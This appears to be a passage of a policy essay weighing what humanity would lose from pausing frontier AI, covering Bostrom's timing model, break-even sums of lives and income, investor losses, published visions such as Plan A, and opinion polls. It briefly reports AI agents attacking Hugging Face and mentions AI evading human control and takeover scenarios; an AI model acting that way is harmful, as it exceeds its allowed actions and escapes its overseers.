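A pause that began in August would have left mathematicians with the model that had failed. They might still have found the proof, since Alpöge guided Claude through much of the work and a pause would not forbid skilled guidance. Other results needed no new model. By July, Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release, had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The benefit that mathematics would have lost is therefore large but uncertain, even though the results are known.

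The effect of such results on patients is harder to predict. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), which covered new results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in geometry, coding theory and other fields, suggests that AI mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. Human mathematics has contributed to such discoveries, but slowly. In the mid-2000s mathematicians worked out how to reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than people had thought necessary. Scanner makers used the idea to shorten MRI scans, and American regulators cleared the first such products in 2017.

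Checking also takes much longer in medicine. Mathematicians could confirm the Riemann proof within a day, while a new drug must go through years of human trials. Biologists also need measurements, which a proof doesn't, and they are often short of good data. The ability to keep track of a very long argument might still help researchers choose better drug targets, so an advocate should list better targets among the possible but unproven losses.

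### Bostrom's case for speed

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about human extinction, makes the largest claim about what people would lose through delay. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

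His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

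Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. His formula for the best launch date implies a level of risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile:

Risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the level is 19%. At that level, another year of research would lower the risk by nearly two percentage points, and about the same share of people would die before they could benefit.

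| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

These waits depend on a death rate that is too high for the next few years. Bostrom gets 1/40, or 2.5% a year, by assuming that the average person has 40 years left and faces the same risk of death each year. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.76% of the world's population because most people are fairly young. At that rate, the formula's 19% falls to about 6%. People who faced a 20% risk would then do best to wait several years instead of eight months.

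The results also depend on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the wait in the top right corner of the table grows from 14 years to 76.

In a more detailed version of his analysis, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers can then study the real system. On that assumption, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is an argument against pausing now but for pausing later. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

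One of his results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is useful to advocates of a pause. The more medicine improves without superintelligence, the fewer people die during a pause, and the longer the pause should be. In one scenario, AGI is available immediately and initially carries a 50% chance of disaster. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, or 6.3 years if other medical advances have already cut deaths to the level he expects from superintelligence.

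Nobody can promise anything close to that from non-frontier AI. Raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 45 would be a more believable hope, though still ambitious. That gain would lengthen the best wait by about 11 months in Bostrom's simpler formula, if research removes 10% of the risk each year. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely large medical gains are without superintelligence, even though he accepts that they could change his answer considerably.

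### A break-even sum

Advocates and critics can compare lives lost to delay with lives saved by caution in a much simpler sum. All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose that frontier AI would eventually save 20 million lives a year, about a third of all deaths, and that a pause delays this by five years. The loss is 100 million lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the pause must reduce the chance of universal death by:

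(5 × 20 million) ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1.2 percentage points

Any reduction above the break-even point saves more lives, on average, than are lost to the delay. If non-frontier AI delivers 30% of the gain anyway, the pause results in 70 million lost lives and the break-even point falls to about 0.85 points.

| Inputs | Break-even if nothing is retained | If 30% is retained |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, 20 million lives a year | 1.22 points | 0.85 points |
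| Two years, 20 million | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Ten years, 20 million | 2.44 | 1.71 |
| Five years, 2 million | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Five years, 62 million (every death) | 3.78 | 2.65 |

The delay from drug trials doesn't change the total much. If AI's medical benefits build up gradually to 20 million lives saved a year, and a pause shifts the whole build-up back by five years, the eventual loss is still 100 million lives. An advocate who says that few lives would be lost to a pause before 2030 may be right, but has left out most of the losses, which would come later.

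The share of benefits retained affects the break-even point less than the other inputs do. Raising that share from zero to 30% lowers the break-even point by less than a third, while increasing the number of lives from 2 million to 62 million raises it about thirtyfold. Describing life under a pause can therefore make the pause seem to give up less, but it can't show whether the pause is worthwhile.

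That depends more on how far a pause would reduce the danger, and estimates of this vary widely. Scher and colleagues think that about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. In one public argument, a supporter of delay thought that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk. If the risk is 10%, halving it would remove five percentage points, about four times the break-even figure. The other person doubted that even a long delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, so the two could disagree about a pause even if they agreed on the number of lives at stake.

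*Guys I might be an e/acc* contains a similar calculation. (E/acc stands for effective accelerationism, a movement in favor of advancing AI quickly.) Its author assumes that 60 million people die each year, that a safe superintelligence would end death immediately, and that a ten-year pause would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. On these assumptions, 600 million people would die during the pause who would otherwise have lived, while the lower extinction risk would save 400 million lives on average, so the author very tentatively leans against a pause.

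Readers noted that the difference is only about 6% of the total deaths in the calculation, so small errors in the guesses could reverse the answer. For example, the calculation would favor a pause if superintelligence only halved the number of deaths, because the pause would then lead to only 300 million additional deaths.

A similar calculation works for lost income. The US government generally values a statistical life at about $10 million when it sets safety rules. The economist Charles Jones explained to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that avoiding a 1% chance of one death is therefore worth $100,000, more than a year of American output per person (around $86,000). If a pause left the economy 6% smaller, about the gap between Anthropic's modest and substantial scenarios for 2030, each American would lose roughly $5,200 a year, or about $103,000 over twenty years. The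 pause would have to reduce each person's risk of death by about one percentage point to offset that loss. Slower growth could therefore do as much harm as delayed medicine, and an advocate who counts only patients may leave out half of what a pause would give up.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom estimated that humanity could spread through space and eventually support more than 10²³ lives. If all those lives count equally, a pause that led to 100 million deaths would be expected to save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by one part in a quadrillion. Almost any delay would then be worthwhile. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* explains Bostrom's estimate but argues against using it this way. Critics reply that a method is flawed if it gives practically no weight to everyone alive today.

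A milder view also favours caution. In a speech the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, the speaker observed that economists are used to recessions, floods and wars, after which people can rebuild. The break-even sum treats a 1% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 82 million people. Because nobody could rebuild after extinction, many would consider that chance worse, even if they cared little about people in the distant future.

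The cures are uncertain as well. If frontier AI has only an even chance of saving 20 million lives a year, the expected loss from a pause halves, and so does the break-even point. But an AI able to prevent a third of all deaths would probably also be more dangerous than one that could not, so a sceptic who lowers the benefit should usually lower the risk too. The estimates of benefit and risk should come from the same forecast.

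Counting lives also leaves out how long they last. Suppose new medicine would give each person it saves another 15 years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. The break-even point would then drop from 1.2 points to less than 0.5 when measured in years of life. If the medicine reversed ageing, the break-even point would rise back towards 1.2, because the people it saved might gain as many centuries as everyone else.

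Harm short of extinction may be the largest practical omission. AI might help someone start a pandemic, put millions of people out of work or keep a dictator in power. If a pause made a disaster that kills 100 million people ten percentage points less likely, it would save 10 million lives on average, a tenth of the loss in the first calculation. A pause could also cause harm. Bostrom's list of possibilities includes a recession, secret military programmes and an enforcement system that becomes oppressive.

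*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses and then resumes the path it would otherwise have followed. The pause removes the danger of taking new steps but not the danger from systems that already exist. If existing systems had a 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone (an invented figure), a five-year pause would add half a percentage point of exposure. It would then need to cut the later risk by about 1.7 points instead of 1.2. The simple version of the model also excludes the possibility that the laboratory might resume with more computing power and move faster.

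Some critics reject this kind of calculation as a way to decide. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom mostly counts how well off people would be and pays little attention to what they want. He thinks ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took the risk. An advocate who accepts this objection should still present the calculation, because people also need to know what they would lose under a pause before they can give informed consent to one.

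People also wouldn't all lose the same amount from a pause. Old and seriously ill people have the most to gain from fast progress and the least time to wait for it, while a healthy 20-year-old could live through a ten-year pause and probably still receive the delayed treatments. A single break-even figure averages over these differences.

### What investors would lose

In May 2026 a private investor estimated how a pause would affect share prices, partly to protect a personal portfolio and partly to judge how much political opposition it would face. The scenario is an international pause during 2028 and 2029 that slows AI progress to a fifth of its usual speed. Spending on training falls by 90% at first, and moderate regulation follows afterward.

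| Group of companies | Immediate change in value | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI laboratories | −69% | −64% |
| Chip makers | −56% | −50% |
| Makers of AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Largest cloud companies | −34% | −24% |
| Companies outside AI | −12% | −1% |
| All of these together | −28% | −18% |

The immediate loss is about $20 trillion. This estimate rests on bold assumptions, including that without a pause, markets would by 2028 expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040. Some of the model's outputs are also inconsistent, since its summary lists an implied loss of $840 trillion for the AI sector, more than eleven times the value of all the companies in the table. The order of the groups is more believable than the amounts.

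One variable in the model, which the investor calls training dependence, is closely related to the retained share in the break-even sum. It measures how much of AI's near-term economic value depends on new abilities from frontier training runs rather than on using and refining existing models. The overall fall is 27.8% at the investor's middle setting of 0.5, 22.2% at 0.25, and 31.2% at 0.8.

Shareholders would lose heavily even if existing AI models supplied most of AI's near-term value. Investors pay for profits many years ahead, and in the economic model, regulation holds AI to half its unrestricted pace after the pause. This is probably also why a four-year pause costs shareholders only slightly more than a one-year pause (29.6% versus 27.5%).

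An advocate can't reassure investors by pointing to hospitals that keep their software. But a critic who has already counted the lives and output a pause would give up shouldn't add the $20 trillion in share value to them. Much of a share price is a forecast of those same future goods, and the rest includes profits that one company would have taken from another.

### Whether less investment would shrink what is left

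In the investor's model, companies outside AI recover almost fully within a year, so most hospitals and factories could probably still afford software. Their suppliers are more vulnerable. The model shows AI revenue falling by 2% in 2028 instead of growing by 63%, then growing by 33% in 2029. Customers would still be paying for a great deal of AI, but suppliers would have planned for far more.

Chips would be plentiful at first. The imaginary company with 100,000 chips, which had used only 40,000 to answer users, could now use nearly all 100,000 for that. If a fifth of the original chips wore out each year and investors refused to pay for replacements, the company would be back to 40,000 after three years and have fewer after that. It would buy new chips only if users paid enough to cover them. At present, shareholders hoping for much larger profits later may be bearing part of that cost.

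A laboratory that lost two-thirds of its value might also close, or drop its less profitable services. Another company could buy its models, but a hospital that had built its records system around one of them might face months of disruption.

A pause could help or hurt drug development. The investor expects interest rates in 2029 to be about 7% with a pause and 11% without one, because a pause would reduce borrowing by AI companies. A drug that will earn $1 billion in ten years is worth $508 million today at 7% but only $352 million at 11%, so lower rates would make long trials easier to finance. But frightened investors often avoid small biotechnology companies, and a country with slower growth would have less to spend on new medicines.

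Nobody has estimated the combined effect. If weak investment halved the retained share in the break-even calculation, from 30% to 15%, the pause would have to reduce the chance of universal death by 1.04 percentage points instead of 0.85. Governments could prevent some of this loss by paying for chips and trials, as they did for the Covid vaccines. An advocate who relies on this should include the cost in the description of life under a pause.

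## How published descriptions handle the benefits

People who want to restrict AI can draw on five published texts that describe good futures with some limit on AI. Three of them rely on specialised tools or on technologies other than AI, and two rely on general models stronger than any that exist today. A reader can check each text for the six elements of the invented claim about discharge letters at the start: a date, a source of benefit, the steps from the AI to the person who benefits, an amount, a way to check the result later and an admitted drawback.

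### Doing without general AI

The oldest of the five, *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, had appeared on the forum LessWrong by December 2023. Its author was responding to people who think the world will stagnate or collapse unless somebody builds a safe AGI to rescue it. Some supporters of a pause blame this despair for the AI race. The author lists fourteen sources of hope, including cheap solar and nuclear power, space travel, longer lives, taxes on land, new cities and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population and might eliminate malaria.

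Only one item depends much on AI. The author expects large productivity gains from combining robots and software with "the AI we already have" in restaurants, factories, cleaning and maintenance. A pause would allow this, but the author gives no date or amount, and robots still cost too much for most of those jobs. Since little of the list involves AI, advocates of a pause could promise nearly all of it without breaking any rule on training. But a patient who hoped AI would find a cure wants to know what would happen to that cure under a pause, and cheap electricity would not replace it.

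The most specific proposal concerns medicines. Instead of spending years on the regulatory process, a company would have to convince traders in a prediction market, who bet on future events, that its drug was safe and effective enough. Private insurers would cover the liability. But the traders would still need evidence, most of which comes from human trials. Regulatory review takes only about a year, so the market would save little time unless people accepted drugs on weaker evidence.

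The author admits that some items are speculative and that a good future without AGI may be unlikely, but asks readers to imagine one anyway. The essay lists no drawbacks of going without AGI, because the author compares the good future with collapse rather than with a future in which AGI goes well.

Readers mostly attacked the examples. One objected that the last item on the list, dath ilan, is a fictional planet, whose average inhabitant is unusually clever and cooperative, and that fiction is not evidence. The same reader thought that falling birth rates and engineered diseases would probably be fatal to a world without advanced AI. Another doubted the hopes for longer lives. The businessman Bryan Johnson experiments on himself to slow his ageing and is improving his test results, but nobody will know whether he lives longer until he is old. This reader thought AI might predict the effects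 of such treatments much sooner. Someone suggested in reply that a successor to AlphaFold could help without AGI. Such a system would need data on how treatments affect ageing, however, which take decades to collect.

Readers also argued at length about whether SpaceX could survive without government money. The argument had little to do with AI, but it shows that naming a real company gives critics accounts to look up, which a general hope for space travel would not.

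### Tools that stay under human control

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, does compare futures with and without AGI. In "Engineering the future", chapter 9 of his long essay *Keep The Future Human*, he claims that people can get almost everything they want from AI without AGI, and "may lose surprisingly little" by not building it.

Aguirre's limit depends on a system's autonomy (whether it acts on its own), generality (how many kinds of task it can handle) and capability (how well it does them). A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is capable. Aguirre worries least about systems like these, which have only one of the three properties. Systems with two are more useful and need careful management. He would forbid systems that are strong in all three.

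This rule would permit some systems that a compute threshold would forbid. A successor to the larger version of Evo 2, for example, would pass Aguirre's test because it would be capable but narrow. Aguirre also expects limits on computation and assumes that specialised systems fall well below them, which is true of most but not of the larger Evo 2.

Autonomy is hard to regulate because it depends on how people use a model. A developer can use a simple loop to turn a model that answers questions into an agent. A program gives the model a goal, carries out the step it proposes, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step. Regulators would have to monitor how people used every strong general model to make sure nobody had done this.

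Aguirre wants any autonomous system to come with a guarantee, meaning a number for the chance of a given failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes mathematical proofs can eventually provide the reason. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and AI has become far better at long proofs since he wrote. But a proof requires an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody has an exact statement of everything a hospital's AI must never do.

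Aguirre's rule and a pause would also leave different AI systems in use. He says that in most current systems, people still make the key decisions. People did not make them for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A pause on training in 2027 could leave agents of that kind in use, even though they come close to his limit. The pause would also forbid some stronger models that only answer questions, which he would allow. Advocates therefore need to decide which policy they are describing before they repeat his promises.

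In medicine, Aguirre would give biologists, chemists and medical researchers better tools instead of building artificial scientists. He also wants the US government to fund AI-assisted research through the Department of Energy and the main federal agencies for science and health. He doesn't say when the benefits would arrive or how large they would be. He admits that curing every disease would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but replies that almost everyone could still benefit if people waited until AGI was safe. Whether almost everyone could depends on how long the wait is. At the current death rate of 0.76% a year, about 7% of the people alive today would die within ten years and a fifth within thirty. The true shares would be higher, because the death rate of a fixed group rises as its members age.

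The research organisation RAND has estimated the economic cost of limiting AI to tools. It simulated one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which autonomous AI can replace them completely. The autonomous economy grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). If the tool economy grew by 2% a year, the autonomous economy would be 44% larger than the tool economy after ten years at the average gap, or 29% larger at the median.

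RAND treats these results as an upper bound because they depend on developers having made autonomous AI safe and deployed it successfully. But even with half the average gap, the economy with AI tools would be about a sixth smaller after ten years than the one with autonomous AI, and many people would consider that a large loss.

Aguirre expects tools to cause problems of their own, including better scams, addictive content tailored to each person and large job losses over several years. He suggests a basic income, payments to people whose data trained the models, and public ownership of shares in AI companies. He would also restrict public downloads of powerful models, because users can remove the safeguards. A hospital might then have to rent any future model from a company instead of keeping its own copy. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether society could manage even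 these tools.

### Putting a scenario to forecasters

Aguirre also contributed to a project to describe a future with tool AI in more detail. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies. One of them, the Tool AI Pathway, describes a world that develops powerful AI with limited ability to act on its own. The institute said each scenario would include timelines, enabling conditions, tensions and trade-offs. Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts, including the economist Anton Korinek, and revised the reports after several rounds of comments.

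The institute also worked with Metaculus, a site where people estimate the probability of future events, to write forecasting questions about the main milestones. None of the other four texts has anything similar. A good question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, so a vague milestone has to be made precise first. Forecasters with no stake in the scenario can then estimate how likely the milestone is.

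But a forecast for a milestone does not show whether tool AI would deliver it. Suppose forecasters give a medical milestone a 60% chance by 2032, and think there is a 10% chance that governments will restrict AI to tools. (Both figures are invented.) If a is the chance of the milestone under the restriction and b is the chance without it, then:

0.60 = 0.10 × a + 0.90 × b

If tools were certain to deliver the milestone (a = 1), b would be 56%, and if they could never deliver it (a = 0), b would be 67%. The headline forecast is 60% in both cases because it mostly reflects the world forecasters expect, in which the restriction never happens.

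Advocates would learn more from a conditional question, such as whether the milestone will arrive by 2032 if governments restrict AI to tools by 2028. But if governments don't impose the restriction, nobody will find out whose forecast was right.

The institute offered $5,000 in prizes to the eight people who made the best comments on the questions, so the prizes rewarded good arguments rather than accurate forecasts. It also recorded a podcast in which it asked Aguirre to stress-test the scenario, including the incentives and who would be liable for harm. Aguirre had contributed to the scenario, and a critic who had not might have tested it harder.

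### Growth from models nobody has built

The remaining two texts describe much greater benefits because AI keeps improving in both. The more detailed one is *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or permanent rule by a few people.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) released the new scenario on 9 July. In its main version, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues recommend the agreement without expecting it to happen, but they present its effects as predictions, so critics can fairly judge them as forecasts.

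Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, they stop at models about as capable as the best human experts. The plan's case for safety is that people could closely guard these models while using them to help research how to control stronger ones.

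Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the scenario's growth at about 85% a year by 2032–33, fast enough to double the economy in under fourteen months. By comparison, growth in the highest of Anthropic's published scenarios works out at 9.4% a year. Under Plan A, countries limit growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting companies trade permits for it. The proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend, which people need because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

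In the future Kokotajlo describes, robots have built new apartment blocks, so anyone who wants a good home can have one. Goods are so cheap that people feel far richer than they did ten years earlier. Many companies sell equally good AI, and the law makes them disclose what is in it, like the ingredients in food. He expects the social changes to be harder to predict, with today's political factions destroyed and new ideologies in their place.

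The steps behind the growth are fairly clear. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes a figure of 60 million AI agents running continuously at twenty times human speed. Adjusted for speed, their hours would equal those of five billion people working forty-hour weeks. If the agents could do most jobs, growth far above any past rate would be plausible. Critics can doubt whether the agents could do those jobs, and whether mines, factories and power stations could keep up.

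Published figures for the dividend differ. Alexander says it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, while Benzinga reports $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The consultancy Timewell says the AI Futures Project was still correcting the scenario in late September, which may explain part of the difference. Timewell advises anyone quoting a number to say which version it came from.

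The amounts are also easy to misread. In Alexander's version, the dividend grows 64-fold in two years, but under the cap on growth, the economy could grow at most fourfold. The rest must come from a larger share of output going to the dividend, or from adjusting for falling prices and linking the payment to computing power. A payment of $1.6 million is nearly nineteen times current American output per person. It might buy a huge amount of what AI and robots produce, but much less of anything they can't make more of, such as city-center land.

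Most people would receive far less than Americans. Benzinga reports that the American government would pay adults outside the United States and China an average of $1,200 a year at first, rising to $10,000 by 2035. That is a hundredth of the American dividend it describes. It would still transform life in poor countries, but an advocate in Brazil or Kenya should quote the international figure, not the American one.

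Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and the authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4–17% that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

Alexander also says the plan could deliver a cure for cancer by 2035. On the quick drug timeline given earlier, a molecule takes about four years to reach patients, so somebody would have to choose it by the end of 2031, around when the push to train stronger models begins. Expert-level models arrive only in the mid-2030s, so most of the cures found with them would come after 2035 unless trials became much faster.

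### How critics answered Plan A

Economists and investors questioned the growth figures. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, puts the scenario's growth in 2032 at 50% and reports that critics dispute its assumptions about how much extra progress comes from automating research and how quickly AI spreads through the economy. If problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones, doubling the number of AI researchers may produce much less than twice the progress. The investor Jim Chanos joked that the million-dollar dividend would arrive at about the time SpaceX became worth more than the world's annual output.

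Other critics objected to the slowdown. Alexander argues that the choice is between superintelligence in the early 2030s, with all its dangers, and cancer cures in 2035. He concedes that he is wrong about everything if AI was only going to bring a few clever inventions in the 2040s. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that a slowdown would then delay those inventions for no reason. The scenario's promises depend on a forecast of very fast AI progress, so anyone who rejects the forecast has no reason to believe in the benefits.

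In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic called for a stricter policy that would ban all new models but let companies keep offering the ones already in wide use. This is close to the pause whose benefits earlier sections worked out. One of the scenario's writers replied that Plan S, a shutdown that the project describes more briefly, was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A, but admitted that it was less detailed and ended ambiguously. The project has written the fullest account of a good future with AI, but has said much less about life under the policy closest to a strict pause.

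There is a strong argument for filling such gaps. The AI Futures Project believes that most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. In the follow-up post *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) wrote that nobody had publicly worked out a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and asked others to try. An advocate who wrote a year-by-year account of a pause might find problems that a list of benefits would hide, such as a shortage of inspectors in the first year or worn-out chips in the fifth.

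### Cures within ten years

The last text, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, opens with the promise that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also expects much faster growth, abundance and a renaissance of democracy. If the count starts in September 2026, the cures would arrive between 2031 and 2036.

The date is clear, but the rest of the promise is hard to check. Amodei doesn't specify which diseases count as major, or whether a drug that turns a fatal disease into a manageable one counts as a cure. If AI cured ten rare diseases and made no progress on heart disease, people could reasonably disagree about how close he had come. For a drug to reach patients by the end of 2036, researchers would have to choose its molecule by the end of 2032 on the quick timeline, or by the end of 2025 on the slow one. For him to be right about most major diseases, nearly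 all their treatments would have to go through trials at close to the fastest speed.

He also doesn't say whether the five to ten years already include the slowdown he proposes, which he hopes will add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. If they don't, and the cures depend on those models, the range becomes 2032 to 2038.

Amodei writes that the extra time is for making AI safe and for the public to decide how to use it, and he assures readers that progress "will still seem fast". The opening promise doesn't describe anyone going to a clinic or losing a job. A reader who wants to know what a hospital would be like in 2030 under pacing learns only that AI would keep improving.

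Another critic, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was mainly concerned with who should control the pace, given that Amodei's company was winning the race. In late November, Amodei published a second essay, this time using the benefits to argue against a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because AI has great benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts AI's great potential without arguing for it. The missing argument matters more in the second essay than in the first, because readers asked to reject a pause for the sake of the benefits need to know how large those benefits are and how many a pause would delay.

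Lifland, who helped write Plan A, disagrees with Amodei about pausing. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. During the negotiations, people would have to rely on existing models and specialised systems, so even a supporter of Plan A needs to describe life with those.

### What a strict pause can borrow

If a pause began in January 2027, its advocates could not promise growth of 85%, a citizens' dividend of a million dollars or a cure for cancer by 2035, because those depend on models that companies would train in the 2030s. They could not promise Amodei's cures either. The largest benefits promised in all five texts depend on training that a strict pause would forbid.

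Advocates can easily borrow these benefits by accident. The expert-level models in Plan A fall short of superintelligence, so someone who believes the scenario can truthfully say that people could cure cancer without superintelligence. A supporter of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement could use that claim, but a supporter of a pause that holds AI at its 2027 level could not.

Kokotajlo makes one prediction that such a supporter could use. He thinks that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would transform the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did. He probably doesn't underrate stronger models, since he expects AI to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He gives no figure for the comparison, but an advocate could add one from the formula given earlier, under which existing language models would yield a gain of about 7.7% of output over ten years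 if every firm adopted them.

Advocates of a pause at a higher level of AI capability could promise more benefits. Plan A includes a pause in the mid-2030s, so its supporters can promise everything the expert-level models would do. But the world would first have to build those models safely. Most people who want to stop in 2027 think that is too dangerous, so they have to give up the models' benefits to avoid the risk.

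The table below compares the five texts on the six elements. The scores for Foresight are based on the institute's announcement, and those for Amodei apply to his forecast of cures. *AI 2040* gets only "partly" for a later check because its predictions apply only if countries adopt the plan, though governments already publish figures for output and employment. The last row covers a pause that begins in January 2027.

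| Element | *Concrete positive visions* | Keep The Future Human | Foresight Institute | *AI 2040* | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of benefit | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Steps from AI to people | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Amount | No | No | None announced | Yes | Partly |
| Later check | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Admitted cost | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
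| Main promises usable under a strict pause | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | No |

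## Whether a concrete description changes people's minds

Most Americans already think AI is developing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% held this view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports nearly the same share, 63%, for February 2026, even though its survey offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose.

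CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that, in a September 2026 poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not halt it. Advocates of a pause therefore have to persuade people who are already worried to support a halt rather than only a slowdown, and describing the AI they could keep using might help. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, so the evidence has to come from opinion polls, experiments with other messages about AI, and research on climate change and imagination.

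### How the question changes the answer

Majorities back a pause when pollsters ask about one on its own. In July and August 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about a temporary pause on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks", until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, 16% opposed and 17% not sure. The question began with "Some experts have proposed", which may have raised support. In 2023, researchers who used more neutral wording estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research, while YouGov polls had put support at 58–61%.

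Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. A ban on superintelligence would be a different restriction from a pause, and some of these voters might still want companies to train next year's models.

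Many people don't separate the policies. In its 2025 poll, the Future of Life Institute found 73% support for "slow, heavily regulated" development, as well as the 64% support for an "immediate pause" mentioned earlier. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% supported both, even though developers can't build advanced AI slowly during a pause.

The clearest evidence on wording comes from a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full text of each question. Two questions offered voters different alternatives to almost the same temporary ban, which would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a similar comparison in the survey, about a ban on local data centres.

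| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on stronger AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on stronger AI, or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for the ban on stronger AI falls by 42 points when voters are offered guardrails as the alternative instead of no regulation. Party makes much less difference. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. When it was guardrails, 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans did.

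Supporters of a pause could fairly object that the second question describes guardrails that would prevent AI "from evading human control" as if a law could guarantee that. Many of them want a pause precisely because nobody knows how to prevent it. Neither question mentions delayed cures or slower growth, which matter to opponents, or says that voters could keep using the AI they already have. The 63% and the 21% are therefore both opinions about a ban whose effects on daily life the questions didn't describe.

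These polls suggest that a description of life under a pause has to convince people who favor guardrails. Few voters want no rules, so an advocate gains little by showing that a pause is better than having none. It is harder to convince someone who believes that guardrails would make AI safe and still let new medicines arrive on time. Telling them that hospitals would keep their software during a pause gives them no reason to prefer one, because hospitals would also keep it under guardrails.

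### What people expect from AI in medicine

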